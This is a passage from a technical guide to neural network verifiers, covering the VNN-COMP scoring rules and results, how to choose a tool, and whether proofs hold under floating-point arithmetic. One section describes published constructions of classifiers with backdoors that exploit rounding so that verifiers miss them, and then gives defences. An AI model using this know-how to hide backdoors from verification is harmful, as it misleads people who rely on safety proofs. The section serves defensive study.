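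| Virtual processor cores | Memory (GB) | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61 | V100 with 16 GB |
| 32 | 128 | A10G with 24 GB |
| 64 | 256 | none |

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits may total at most six hours. ACAS Xu, for example, has 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. The organisers did not strictly enforce the six-hour cap in 2026, when ml4acopf had 11.5 hours and LinearizeNN had 15. The organisers also measure how long each tool takes to start and adjust its time limits accordingly.

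A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, whether SAT or UNSAT, and loses 150 for a wrong one. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. The points on each benchmark then become a score:

score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the most points any tool earned)

A tool with negative points on a benchmark gets a score of 0 for it. The overall result is the sum of the benchmark scores, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. Earlier competitions gave a bonus for speed, but since 2025 a proof that takes 100 seconds gets as many points as one that takes one second.

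The participating tool teams vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. In 2025 the regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track had 9.

### What a single wrong answer costs

One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, but its effect on the score depends on the size of the benchmark. In 2025 CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, gave 11 correct answers and one wrong one on cersyve, a benchmark of 12 safety certificates for controllers. Its total was 110 − 150 = −40 points, which gave it a score of 0. If it had answered "unknown" instead, it would have scored 91.7.

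CORA also gave one wrong answer on safeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 queries about text classifiers, but the penalty there lowered its score only from 90.9 to 89.5. The wrong answer on the small benchmark lowered its score by more than 60 times as much. Without the two mistakes, CORA would have had 1,080 points overall instead of 987 and would still have come fourth.

A negative total on a benchmark counts as a score of 0, so further mistakes there don't lower a tool's score. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers on the SAT ReLU benchmark and finished with −4,850 points, so it scored 0.

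The rules can reward guessing. An answer that is right with probability p earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 15/16, or about 94 per cent. The threshold for UNSAT is lower, because a wrong UNSAT answer is penalised only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A clean record in the competition is therefore weaker evidence of soundness than the large penalty suggests.

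### The 2025 results

Eight teams submitted tools to VNN-COMP in 2025, and one withdrew. The regular track had 2,699 instances. The organisers scored the results twice because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The official ranking allowed no numerical error, and the alternative allowed a very small one.

| Tool | Official score | Instances solved | Wrong answers | Score with small tolerance |
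|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 529.0 |

NeuralSAT comes from George Mason University and nnenum from Stony Brook University. PyRAT came third on a machine without a graphics card.

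Ranking the tools by instances solved gives a different order from ranking them by score, mainly because safeNLP has 40 per cent of all instances. NNV solved the fewest instances of any tool but came fifth by score. SobolBox's count is inflated. It reported 795 proofs on safeNLP, but α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances and found that only 433 properties hold. SobolBox's developer describes its UNSAT verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

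Because the scores are relative, one tool's questionable answers can also change another tool's score. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples. NNV's proofs and α,β-CROWN's counterexamples total 219, which is 19 more than the number of instances, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. NNV includes a method that suits large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its result. In the official scoring, NNV got 100 and α,β-CROWN got 67.9. With the small tolerance, NNV received 19 penalties and a score of 0, and α,β-CROWN's score rose to 100 although none of its answers had changed.

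### The 2026 results

The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July. Eleven teams had entered 13 tools, as Ladner and colleagues report:

| Place | Tool | Developed at | Regular benchmarks entered (of 24) | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Illinois and others | 24 | 1 |
| 2 | vibecheck | Stony Brook | 24 | – |
| 3 | PyRAT | CEA-List | 24 | 3 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | George Mason | 24 | 2 |
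| 5 | NNV | Vanderbilt | 24 | 5 |
| 6 | CORA | TU Munich | 17 | 4 |
| 7 | Bright | Kent | 11 | – |
| 8 | n2v | Vanderbilt | 24 | – |
| 9 | SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen | 24 | – |
| 10 | ACT | New South Wales | 14 | – |
| 11 | nnenum | Stony Brook | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 11 | 7 |
| 13 | Agate | independent | 17 | – |

The scoring formula stayed the same, but the checks on counterexamples became stricter and VNN-LIB 2.0 came into use. The vote also moved seven of the nine benchmarks from the 2025 extended track into the regular track. This raised a perfect score on the regular track from 1,600 to 2,400, so total scores from the two years are not comparable. The change favours tools that support many kinds of network. In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to solve any instances in two of the seven benchmarks, one on traffic signs and one on controller stability.

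Vibecheck, which came second, is the most surprising entry. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines known techniques such as bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes with a new branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Its ranking shows that a very small team can now build a competitive verifier quickly. The ranking is much weaker evidence that the code is sound, because the competition catches a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

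SuperSimple runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits a query. Its developer entered it as a baseline for what a non-expert can achieve with modest hardware. It beat four tools, all of which entered fewer benchmarks. If it solves nearly every query in a benchmark, that benchmark is too easy to distinguish the leading tools.

A tool can rank low because it entered few benchmarks, since it scores zero on each one it misses. Bright entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks but came seventh, ahead of two tools that entered all of them, so it probably did well on those 11. Agate came last partly because a late bug in its output code made its counterexamples invalid. A user couldn't learn much from either ranking about how the tool handles a supported network today.

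### Settings tuned for each benchmark

Teams fix their settings before the organisers publish the final instances, but they already know the networks and the kinds of property, and many benchmarks return year after year. Teams can therefore tune their tools to each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN developers tuned their ACAS Xu configuration this way, and it would work poorly on an image classifier. NNV's team also chooses a different sequence of methods depending on the benchmark.

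SV-COMP, a similar competition for ordinary software verifiers, requires each tool to use the same parameters for all categories. VNN-COMP allows a separate configuration for each benchmark, so its scores show how well a tool can perform when its developers configure it. Kaulen and colleagues list reducing tuning as one idea for future competitions.

NeuralSAT is the main exception. Its developers write that it needs no parameter tuning to run on the whole range of competition benchmarks. It splits on neurons and uses a technique from logic solvers to learn from finished branches, much as BICCOS does with its cuts.

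The claim comes from the developers, but the results fit it. In 2025 NeuralSAT solved 95 per cent as many instances as α,β-CROWN. The 2025 and 2026 reports also list the same code version for NeuralSAT. If that is not a copying error, an unchanged program came fourth on a partly new set of benchmarks. NeuralSAT is worth trying early for a user who doesn't want to tune anything. The rankings can't show whether it beats α,β-CROWN when both run with default settings, because α,β-CROWN's team did not enter their tool that way.

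### Who chooses the problems

Benchmark proposers often remove instances that are too easy or already have a known answer. For the vision transformer benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team discarded every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample or a CROWN-like method could easily prove robustness. α,β-CROWN then solved 125 of the remaining 200 instances.

That percentage is a poor guide to how the tool performs on ordinary images. Suppose a user starts with 1,000 images, CROWN verifies 500 and an attack finds counterexamples for 300. If the tool settles 125 of the remaining 200, the user has an answer for 925 of the original 1,000, or 92.5 per cent. The filtering also explains why no tool found a counterexample on this benchmark in 2025.

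On CIFAR-100, the same team removed images that plain CROWN could prove but kept a share of about 18 per cent with known counterexamples, to expose unsound tools. The ml4acopf proposers adjusted the size of the input set until a simple attack no longer succeeded easily. Relusplitter rewrites existing networks so that they compute the same function but have more unstable neurons, which makes them harder to verify. Solved percentages can therefore be compared between tools on one benchmark, but not between benchmarks.

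Many of the teams that propose benchmarks also compete. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 25 benchmarks in 2025, four of them in the regular track: NN4Sys, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and SoundnessBench. Without those four, α,β-CROWN has 1,199 of a possible 1,200 points and NeuralSAT has 1,178. This reduces α,β-CROWN's lead from 137 points to 21, but the first four places stay the same.

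This doesn't show that the benchmarks are unfair, since the other teams voted for them and CIFAR-100 lowered α,β-CROWN's official score. CORA's team also proposed a benchmark, and CORA came only fourth on it. The remaining 12 benchmarks are also mostly too easy to separate the top two tools. Still, teams naturally propose problems that suit their own methods, and the score gives a user whose problem resembles the other 12 little reason to prefer α,β-CROWN to NeuralSAT.

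Several organisers also belong to competing teams. According to VNN-COMP's website, the general chairs for 2026 were Taylor Johnson, who works on NNV and n2v, and Stanley Bak, who works on nnenum and vibecheck. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check how the scores were calculated.

### Tools that solve different instances

Two tools with the same score may have solved completely different instances. In the 2022 competition, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not. The leading tools complemented each other that year, and none was best throughout.

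A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that only it solves, and so the number that a collection of tools would lose without it. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit for each instance equally among the tools that solve it.

Suppose there are ten instances. Tools A and B both solve numbers 1 to 8, and tool C solves only 9 and 10.

| Tool | Instances solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
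|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A ranking would put C last, but a user who already has A gains two more instances by adding C and none by adding B. Marginal contribution alone would also be misleading, because it is zero for both A and B even though one of them is essential.

By 2025, other tools could add less to α,β-CROWN's results than before. It solved every instance on 12 of the 16 regular benchmarks and left 124 of the 2,699 instances unsolved, nearly all of them on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the CORA benchmark. A second tool is still useful for checking an answer, and the other tools may complement each other more than they complement α,β-CROWN.

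Tools can also differ in which verdict they are good at. On the CORA benchmark, α,β-CROWN scored 100 and nnenum 15, almost entirely because α,β-CROWN found 131 counterexamples and nnenum found 4. Their proof counts were close, with 22 for α,β-CROWN and 19 for nnenum. A user could run a separate attack first and then use nnenum for the proofs, without needing a graphics card.

### Choosing a tool from the published results

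The results for individual benchmarks are more useful than the overall ranking. A sensible first step is to find the benchmark most similar to one's own problem in its type of network, number of inputs and kind of property. These are the numbers of instances solved in 2025:

| Problem | Closest benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small controller with few inputs | ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 185 | 186 |
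| Safety certificate for a controller | cersyve | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | – |
| Text classifier on sentence embeddings | safeNLP | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,070 | 978 | 976 |
| Residual image classifier | TinyImageNet | 200 | 175 | 153 | 103 | – |
| Vision transformer | ViT | 200 | 125 | 67 | 83 | – |
| Very large convolutional network | VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | – | 14 | 15 |
| Power grid model with sines and cosines | ml4acopf | 69 | 63 | – | 39 | – |

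A dash means the tool has no result for that benchmark. For small controllers, the table gives no reason to choose one of these tools over another, so a user can choose by installation, licence and speed. On the first ACAS Xu instance, nnenum took 1.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 8.5, including about 6 seconds of start-up. The start-up time matters to someone who runs thousands of small queries separately. For image classifiers and transformers, α,β-CROWN has a clear lead.

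The network in the VGGNet16 benchmark has 138 million parameters, but some of the queries change only a single pixel. The fifteen instances nnenum solved therefore don't show that it can prove robustness against changes to a whole image on a network that large.

Penalties are worth checking on their own, because a tool that solves many instances but claims a property holds despite a valid counterexample is a poor choice for safety work. The published tables count SAT and UNSAT verdicts separately, so a user who mainly needs proofs can compare tools by their UNSAT counts.

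The last step is to run two or three candidates on about ten of the user's own queries. The best starting points are the α,β-CROWN team's configuration for the closest benchmark and NeuralSAT's defaults. If both verifiers fail on most queries, but SuperSimple's simple pipeline solved many instances of that benchmark, the problem is more likely to be the user's encoding or model.

### Taking part

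A researcher whose problem resembles none of the benchmarks can propose a new benchmark, even without a verifier. The proposer supplies the ONNX networks, the VNN-LIB files, the time limits and a script that generates instances from a random seed. By changing the seed, the organisers can draw instances that teams have not tuned for. It helps to include some easy instances, so that weaker tools can take part, and some with known counterexamples. The tool teams then vote on the benchmark, so one whose networks use operators that few tools support will probably end up in the extended track.

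Tool developers write the three scripts and choose a machine. Since the organisers published their evaluation platform in 2026, developers can run the same benchmarks in a Docker container on their laboratory's own server, so they no longer have to rely on the organisers' cloud budget for testing. Agate's invalid counterexamples are a good reason to test the whole process there, including the output format.

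Participation is remote, and nobody has to attend the conference. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, gave this timetable:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Register interest (later entries are possible) |
| 2 April | Online meeting about the rules |
| 1 May | Final rules |
| 8 May | New benchmarks due |
| 15 May | Papers about tools and benchmarks due |
| 29 May | Vote on benchmarks |
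| 30 June | Final tool scripts due |
| 24–25 July | Results |

Some of these dates slipped. Teams were still discussing benchmarks in June, and the final tools arrived by mid-July.

Participants can also publish a peer-reviewed paper of four to six pages about their tool or benchmark. Under VNN-COMP's instructions, tool papers must include a section on setup and should give the exact version and the configuration used for each benchmark. These papers are a better starting point than the ranking for a user who wants to reproduce a result. However, they are optional, and they are due before the competition, so the final settings may differ.

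## Does a proof hold for the floating-point network that is deployed?

A proof does not necessarily hold for the deployed network. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but the deployed program rounds the result of almost every operation. The difference is usually tiny, but it matters if the property holds only narrowly, if the program uses low precision, or if someone has built the network to exploit it.

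### Rounding and the order of addition

A 64-bit floating-point number holds 53 binary digits. Just above 2⁵³, the numbers that fit are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 doesn't fit. It lies halfway between its two neighbours, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2⁵³. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions:

(2⁵³ + 1) + 1 = 2⁵³
2⁵³ + (1 + 1) = 2⁵³ + 2

Precision matters too, because a 32-bit floating-point number holds only 24 significant binary digits. The expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, computed from left to right, is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

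A neuron adds up a long list of products, and the user rarely controls the order in which they are added. Parallel hardware splits the sum into parts, and the split can depend on the processor, the software library and the batch size. It can also change between runs.

Rounding can also break a property of a network with no large numbers in it. Take the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₂ between −1 and 1 and x₁ at most 1 − 2⁻²⁴, the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1. In exact arithmetic, the maximum of y is 2 − 2⁻²⁴, reached when x₁ is at its limit and x₂ = 1. A 32-bit program can't represent that number exactly and rounds it to 2. A verifier can therefore correctly prove y < 2 for the exact network, although the program outputs 2.

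### Three different guarantees

An UNSAT verdict can mean three different things, depending on how the verifier handles rounding:

| Guarantee | What it covers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method, ordinary rounding inside the verifier | The exact network, if the verifier's own rounding errors do no harm | The proof is false even for the exact network |
| Theoretical soundness | The exact network, despite the verifier's rounding | The deployed program computes something else |
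| Practical soundness | Every output that the deployed program can produce | The user describes the deployment wrongly |

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) introduces the terms theoretical and practical soundness. A verifier can achieve theoretical soundness by rounding outwards, with every lower limit rounded down and every upper limit rounded up. Its interval then always contains the exact result.

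The interval may still miss the result that a program computes. In the example with 2⁵³, a verifier that adds 1 + 1 first gets 2 and then 2⁵³ + 2, both without rounding. Its interval is the single point 2⁵³ + 2, which excludes the 2⁵³ that a program gets by adding in the other order. If the verifier had used that order, its interval would have run from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 and contained both results.

Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a deployment may add numbers in any order. Sorting the numbers by size does not reliably find the smallest possible result. CROWN's tighter relaxations don't help, because for a sum of fixed numbers CROWN does the same calculation as plain intervals. Interval bounds are practically sound if the deployment always uses one known order and the verifier follows it with the same precision and rounding.

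Running the verifier in higher precision reduces its own errors, but the proof is still about the exact network. A proof certificate checked in exact arithmetic is also about the exact network. Declaring tensors as `float32` in VNN-LIB 2.0 specifies a property of the floating-point network, but it doesn't make a verifier able to verify that property.

### Networks built to fool a verifier

The first of these attacks, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021), targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes its queries to a mixed-integer programming solver. The attack uses a small network with one input between 0 and 1, in which one neuron computes ω − ω + 1 for a very large ω. The network adds the 1 last and gets the correct value, 1. A solver may rearrange the sum to ω + 1 − ω, which rounds to 0, and the verifier then misses one of the network's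 two classes.

They tried 500 values of another parameter with 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. In every case, MIPVerify reported that all inputs had the same class, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its solver. The reports were false for the exact network too, so this was a failure of theoretical soundness.

A weight of ω = 2⁵⁴ is easy to notice, so "Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier" also spreads it over 20 or 50 layers whose weights multiply to ω. With 50 layers, a typical weight is only about 2.1. These networks still fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers in at least 92 per cent of cases at ω = 2⁵⁴, and in every case at larger values. The same construction can hide a backdoor in an ordinary image classifier, such as one that switches on when the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05.

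As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues propose changing the weights very slightly at random. A change of one part in a billion shifts 2⁵⁴ by about 18 million, so the two large terms no longer cancel. They expect other numerical attacks to work despite this defence.

Szász and colleagues studied the difference between the exact network and the deployed one by adding "detector" neurons to an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers. Each detector computes a sum whose value depends on the precision or the order of addition, and certain values activate a backdoor that makes the classifier behave maliciously. The classifier's accuracy is 98.11 per cent in normal operation and 0.11 per cent when the backdoor is active.

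They tested ten configurations of eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, both part of α,β-CROWN. They did not test Marabou. They ran each configuration on the first 100 MNIST test images, and it passed if it reported none of them as robust. They also ran the order-dependent networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images.

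| Network | The detector's sum | Exact value | Malicious when the sum is | Environments where it was malicious | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on the version | Those with the targeted precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order1 | 15 blocks, each adding up to ω, then adding 1, then subtracting ω in parts | 15 | not 0 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
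| Order2 | 512 terms of 2/512, then ω − ω | 2 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then ω − ω | 512 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

In PyTorch on a GPU, the backdoor in Order1 was active with one image per batch but not with ten. A user who tested the network in batches of ten and deployed it on single images would have missed the backdoor.

In exact arithmetic, Order1 is malicious, so a theoretically sound verifier has to catch it. Order2 and Order3 behave normally in exact arithmetic, so a verdict of "robust" is correct for the exact network but wrong for some possible deployments. Order3 is a longer version of the example with 2⁵³. Outward rounding reveals its backdoor only if ω comes first or second among the 513 weights, which has a chance of about 0.4 per cent in a random order.

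One of the failures looks more serious because the proof appears to be false even for the network in exact arithmetic. The Precision network for the 32-bit version of β-CROWN behaved maliciously in 64-bit arithmetic, where the detector's sum is 1, and the exact sum is also 1.

Order3 did not behave maliciously in any tested environment. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should catch it anyway, because nobody can list all the orders that a complex system might use. Their argument is reasonable for a network from an untrusted supplier, but Order3 is weak evidence about accidental failures, since it needs both an unusual sum and an unusual order to misbehave.

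### What this means for ordinary networks

Training is unlikely to produce such a detector by accident. The detector needs two huge terms that cancel exactly, while random training steps and weight decay usually leave a network insensitive to small changes in its weights. Rounding can still invalidate proofs about ordinary networks, but so far researchers have had to search for the inputs on which the proofs fail.

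Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained small, robust classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in a standard way and left their weights alone. They chose 32 images per dataset that MIPVerify had proved robust and attacked each one as follows:

1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Changing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would have made the proof fail.
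2. They used MIPVerify to find the point in the allowed region where the correct class had the smallest lead.
3. They made up to 1,000 rounds of random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel and kept those that reduced the lead.

They repeated this for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, which gave 320 cases. They found a misclassified image in 82 cases, each inside the region MIPVerify had verified as safe. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. Many of the other cases failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before it found a point close enough to the boundary.

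The size of the errors gives a rough idea of the risk for an image that nobody chose to make the proof fail. The search succeeded in every case where the correct class led by less than 0.00000083, and the largest lead it overcame was 0.00032. If the smallest leads of proved images were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an error of 0.00000083 could overturn about one proof in a million, and an error of 0.00032 about one in 3,000. Real leads are not spread evenly, but an accidental failure should be rare at 32 bits.

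Loose bounds provide some protection against false proofs. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds weren't tight enough so close to the boundary. To get a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to construct a network. CROWN merged several of the network's layers into one matrix, which rounds differently from the separate layers, and Jia and Rinard found misclassified inputs for all five convolution methods.

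This protection is not complete even for ordinary networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) attacked a deliberately conservative certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and still found certified inputs with a misclassified neighbour inside the certified distance. The networks were trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. At 32 bits, these distances were far too small to matter in practice, but in the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16, some were large enough to matter. Verifying a 32-bit model and then deploying it at 16 bits for speed is therefore much riskier than deploying it at 32 bits.

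### The tolerance dispute at VNN-COMP 2025

Rounding also led to the two scorings of the 2025 competition, although nobody had designed the benchmarks to exploit it. The organisers check each counterexample by running its input through the network in ONNX Runtime, and some counterexamples that had worked on the tool's machine failed this check. According to Kaulen and colleagues, earlier competitions had not revealed this problem.

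Such near misses are not surprising, because a search usually stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, and a linear programming solver often returns a point exactly on it. For example, Marabou's first candidate solution for the query y ≥ 2.5 had y = 2.5.

The official scoring allowed no shortfall, while the alternative allowed one of up to 10⁻⁶. These are the numbers of wrong results on the regular track:

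| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN, nnenum | 0 | 0 |

All the additional errors were UNSAT verdicts that conflicted with a newly accepted counterexample. The number of SAT verdicts credited to each tool stayed the same, so the strict scoring seems to have credited both sides of some contradictions, as it did with NNV and α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the choice changed the ranking only by swapping NNV and nnenum in fifth and sixth place.

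Both rules can score a tool wrongly. With zero tolerance, a false proof can go unpenalised because the counterexample narrowly fails on the organisers' machine. Adding a tolerance can penalise correct proofs. Suppose the property is that the two-neuron network's output y stays below 2.0000005. The exact maximum is 2, so UNSAT is correct. But at the input (1, 0), y is within 10⁻⁶ of the threshold, so the lenient rule would accept that input as a counterexample and deduct 150 points from every tool with a correct proof.

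PyRAT's two penalties therefore don't show that it is unsound, and NeuralSAT's increase from 5 to 17 is weaker evidence of unsoundness than it looks. SobolBox's increase is easier to interpret because its UNSAT verdicts are not proofs. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research on counterexamples that work on all hardware, but tool developers can already do something simpler by continuing the search after the first violation until the property fails by a clear margin.

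### Remedies and their costs

**Outward rounding** protects a proof against the verifier's own rounding errors. It must cover every step, including the calculations that set up the problem for a solver, and the solver must also be conservative. Jia and Rinard consider this more practical than solving the problem in exact fractions, which would probably be too slow and would give a guarantee only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic.

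PyRAT's developers say it maintains floating-point soundness. According to Murray, PyRAT ensures that its own rounding doesn't invalidate a proof, but its formal guarantee applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic. PyRAT therefore aims for what the table above calls theoretical soundness.

ERAN, a verifier that includes the DeepPoly and DeepZ methods, aims to give proofs that hold for the deployed floating-point network. Murray calls it the only publicly available verifier of its kind that claims this and can handle networks of the size he tested. But DeepPoly and DeepZ missed the Precision and Order3 backdoors, so the claim doesn't extend to every precision and order of operations.

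**Order-independent bounds** avoid the need to know the order. When a program adds n numbers a₁, …, aₙ, each number goes through at most n − 1 additions, whatever the order. Each addition changes its result by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit and 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic. Therefore

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) · (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

For 2⁵³ + 1 + 1, the right-hand side is slightly more than 2, so the bound covers both possible results. For Order3, the right-hand side is about 1,026 and the exact sum is 512, so the computed sum lies between about −514 and 1,538. This range includes 0, so a verifier that used it would not have missed the backdoor.

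Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the exact smallest sum over all summation orders is NP-hard, but a safe bound is enough for a verifier. The bound is loose because it grows with the number of terms and ignores any cancellation between them. It also assumes that the program adds up these products, so Winograd convolution, which calculates different intermediate values, would need its own analysis.

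**Murray's floating-point certifier** applies error bounds of this type to a whole network. It starts from a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the lead m of the correct class can change as the input moves. In exact arithmetic, an input is robust up to distance ε if m > Lε for every competing class. The floating-point version requires

m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where E₁ limits the rounding error at the original input and E₂ limits it everywhere within distance ε. With m = 0.5, L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the certificate holds only if the two errors add up to less than 0.2.

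The certifier computes these limits layer by layer. If D is the error limit after one layer, the limit after the next is αD + β, where α is roughly the most the next layer can stretch a vector and β is the rounding error it adds. With α = 1.5 and β = 0.00001 in each layer, the limit after eight layers is about 0.0005. The certifier also checks that no number can grow too large for the format.

The certifier rejected all the misleading examples that Murray had constructed, with at least 30 for each of eight combinations of network and number format. These are its results on 10,000 ordinary test images per dataset, in 32-bit arithmetic:

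| Dataset | Certified, exact arithmetic (%) | Certified, floating-point (%) | Average increase in the lead required (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 4 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 109 |

Each certificate takes about a millisecond once the certifier has computed the network's constants. The CIFAR-10 network may still behave correctly on the images that lost their certificates, but the error bounds are too loose to prove it. Before deployment, a user can tighten E₁ by also running each test image in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference. With this measurement, 25.57 per cent of CIFAR-10 images are both classified correctly and certified, compared with 35.95 per cent in exact arithmetic.

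The method fails at 16 bits because it requires the number of inputs to a layer, multiplied by the unit roundoff u, to be well below 1. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, this product is 0.00005 at 32 bits, 0.38 in float16 and 3.1 in bfloat16. In float16, the certifier certified none of the test images. The method also covers only fully connected ReLU networks and Euclidean distances, so it can't replace α,β-CROWN or Marabou on most of their queries.

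**Exact constraint solving** encodes the floating-point operations directly. SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic constraints, can in principle model each operation bit by bit. QNNVerifier translates the network into a program and checks it with a verifier for ordinary software. Such methods are precise but scale badly. FMIPVerify instead encloses the floating-point operations in real-number intervals and uses mixed-integer programming. Its evaluation used only images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels.

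**Quantisation** removes the problem by changing the network. Integer addition gives the same result in any order if the numbers don't overflow. Jia and Rinard also describe a version for floating-point hardware. If all correct values are multiples of 0.001 and no implementation is wrong by more than 0.0001, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. The user then has to train and verify the quantised network, a much less studied topic.

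### What a user should do

The user first has to decide whether to trust the source of the network. If the user trained it, the main risk is that a property holds only narrowly, and a safety margin removes most of that risk. If it comes from an untrusted supplier, a proof about exact arithmetic isn't enough, because the supplier may have hidden a backdoor that exploits rounding. Changing the weights slightly before verification would defeat the known attack on MIPVerify and presumably the detectors as well, since they also rely on exact cancellation. The user then has to deploy the changed network.

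α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Repeating the most important proofs at 64 bits takes little extra effort and reduces the verifier's own rounding errors. The deployed program should use at least the precision for which the user has checked the margin, and a change to 16 bits requires a new check.

To choose a margin, it helps to measure how far the deployed program strays from a 64-bit reference. In this code, `net` runs on the target hardware and `batches` contains inputs from the allowed region:

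```
import copy
exact = copy.deepcopy(net).double().cpu()
gap = 0.0
for x in batches:
    ref = exact(x.double().cpu())
    for size in [1, 10, len(x)]:
        out = torch.cat([net(p) for p in x.split(size)])
        diff = (out.double().cpu() - ref).abs().max()
        gap = max(gap, diff.item())
print(gap)
```

If the largest difference is 0.000002, a margin of 0.001 is 500 times as large. To prove y < 2.5 with that margin, the user asserts `(>= Y_0 2.499)` in the property file instead of `(>= Y_0 2.5)`. For a robustness query, the user can get the same margin by adding 0.001 to the last-layer bias of every competing class, in the verifier's copy of the network only.

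A measured margin is good evidence but not a guarantee, because the test may have missed the worst input. Jia and Rinard give the same warning about verifying a slightly larger ε than necessary. For small networks, the user can calculate a guaranteed limit on the error. In the two-neuron network, each of the two inner sums is wrong by at most 2⁻²⁴ at 32 bits and the final sum by at most 2⁻²³, so the total error is at most 2⁻²², or 0.00000024. The exact maximum is 2, which is 0.5 below the limit in the property y < 2.5. That gap is about two million times the largest possible error, so the property still holds.

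The limits of the input set need a margin too. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.1 becomes 0.1000000015, which is slightly more than its 64-bit value. An input that the program stores as 0.1 in 32 bits lies just outside a box whose upper limit the verifier read as 0.1 in 64 bits. Widening each side of the box by a millionth covers this for inputs between 0 and 1.

Users should rerun every counterexample on the target hardware with the deployed program's batch size. If a counterexample breaks the property only on some machines, the user can continue the attack from that point to look for a clearer violation. If the attack finds none, the property is still too close to its limit to count as proved for the deployment.

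Fixing the software version, hardware and batch size reduces the number of ways the program can behave. In PyTorch, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` makes runs on the same machine more reproducible, but it doesn't make different machines produce the same results.

A published result should state:

- whether the proof is about the exact network or the deployed program
- the verifier's precision, whether it rounds outwards, and which solver it used
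- the precision, hardware, software library and batch size of the deployment
- the margin in the property and the largest difference measured
- the tolerance used to check counterexamples, and the machines on which they worked

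## How can a verifier's claim of proof be checked?

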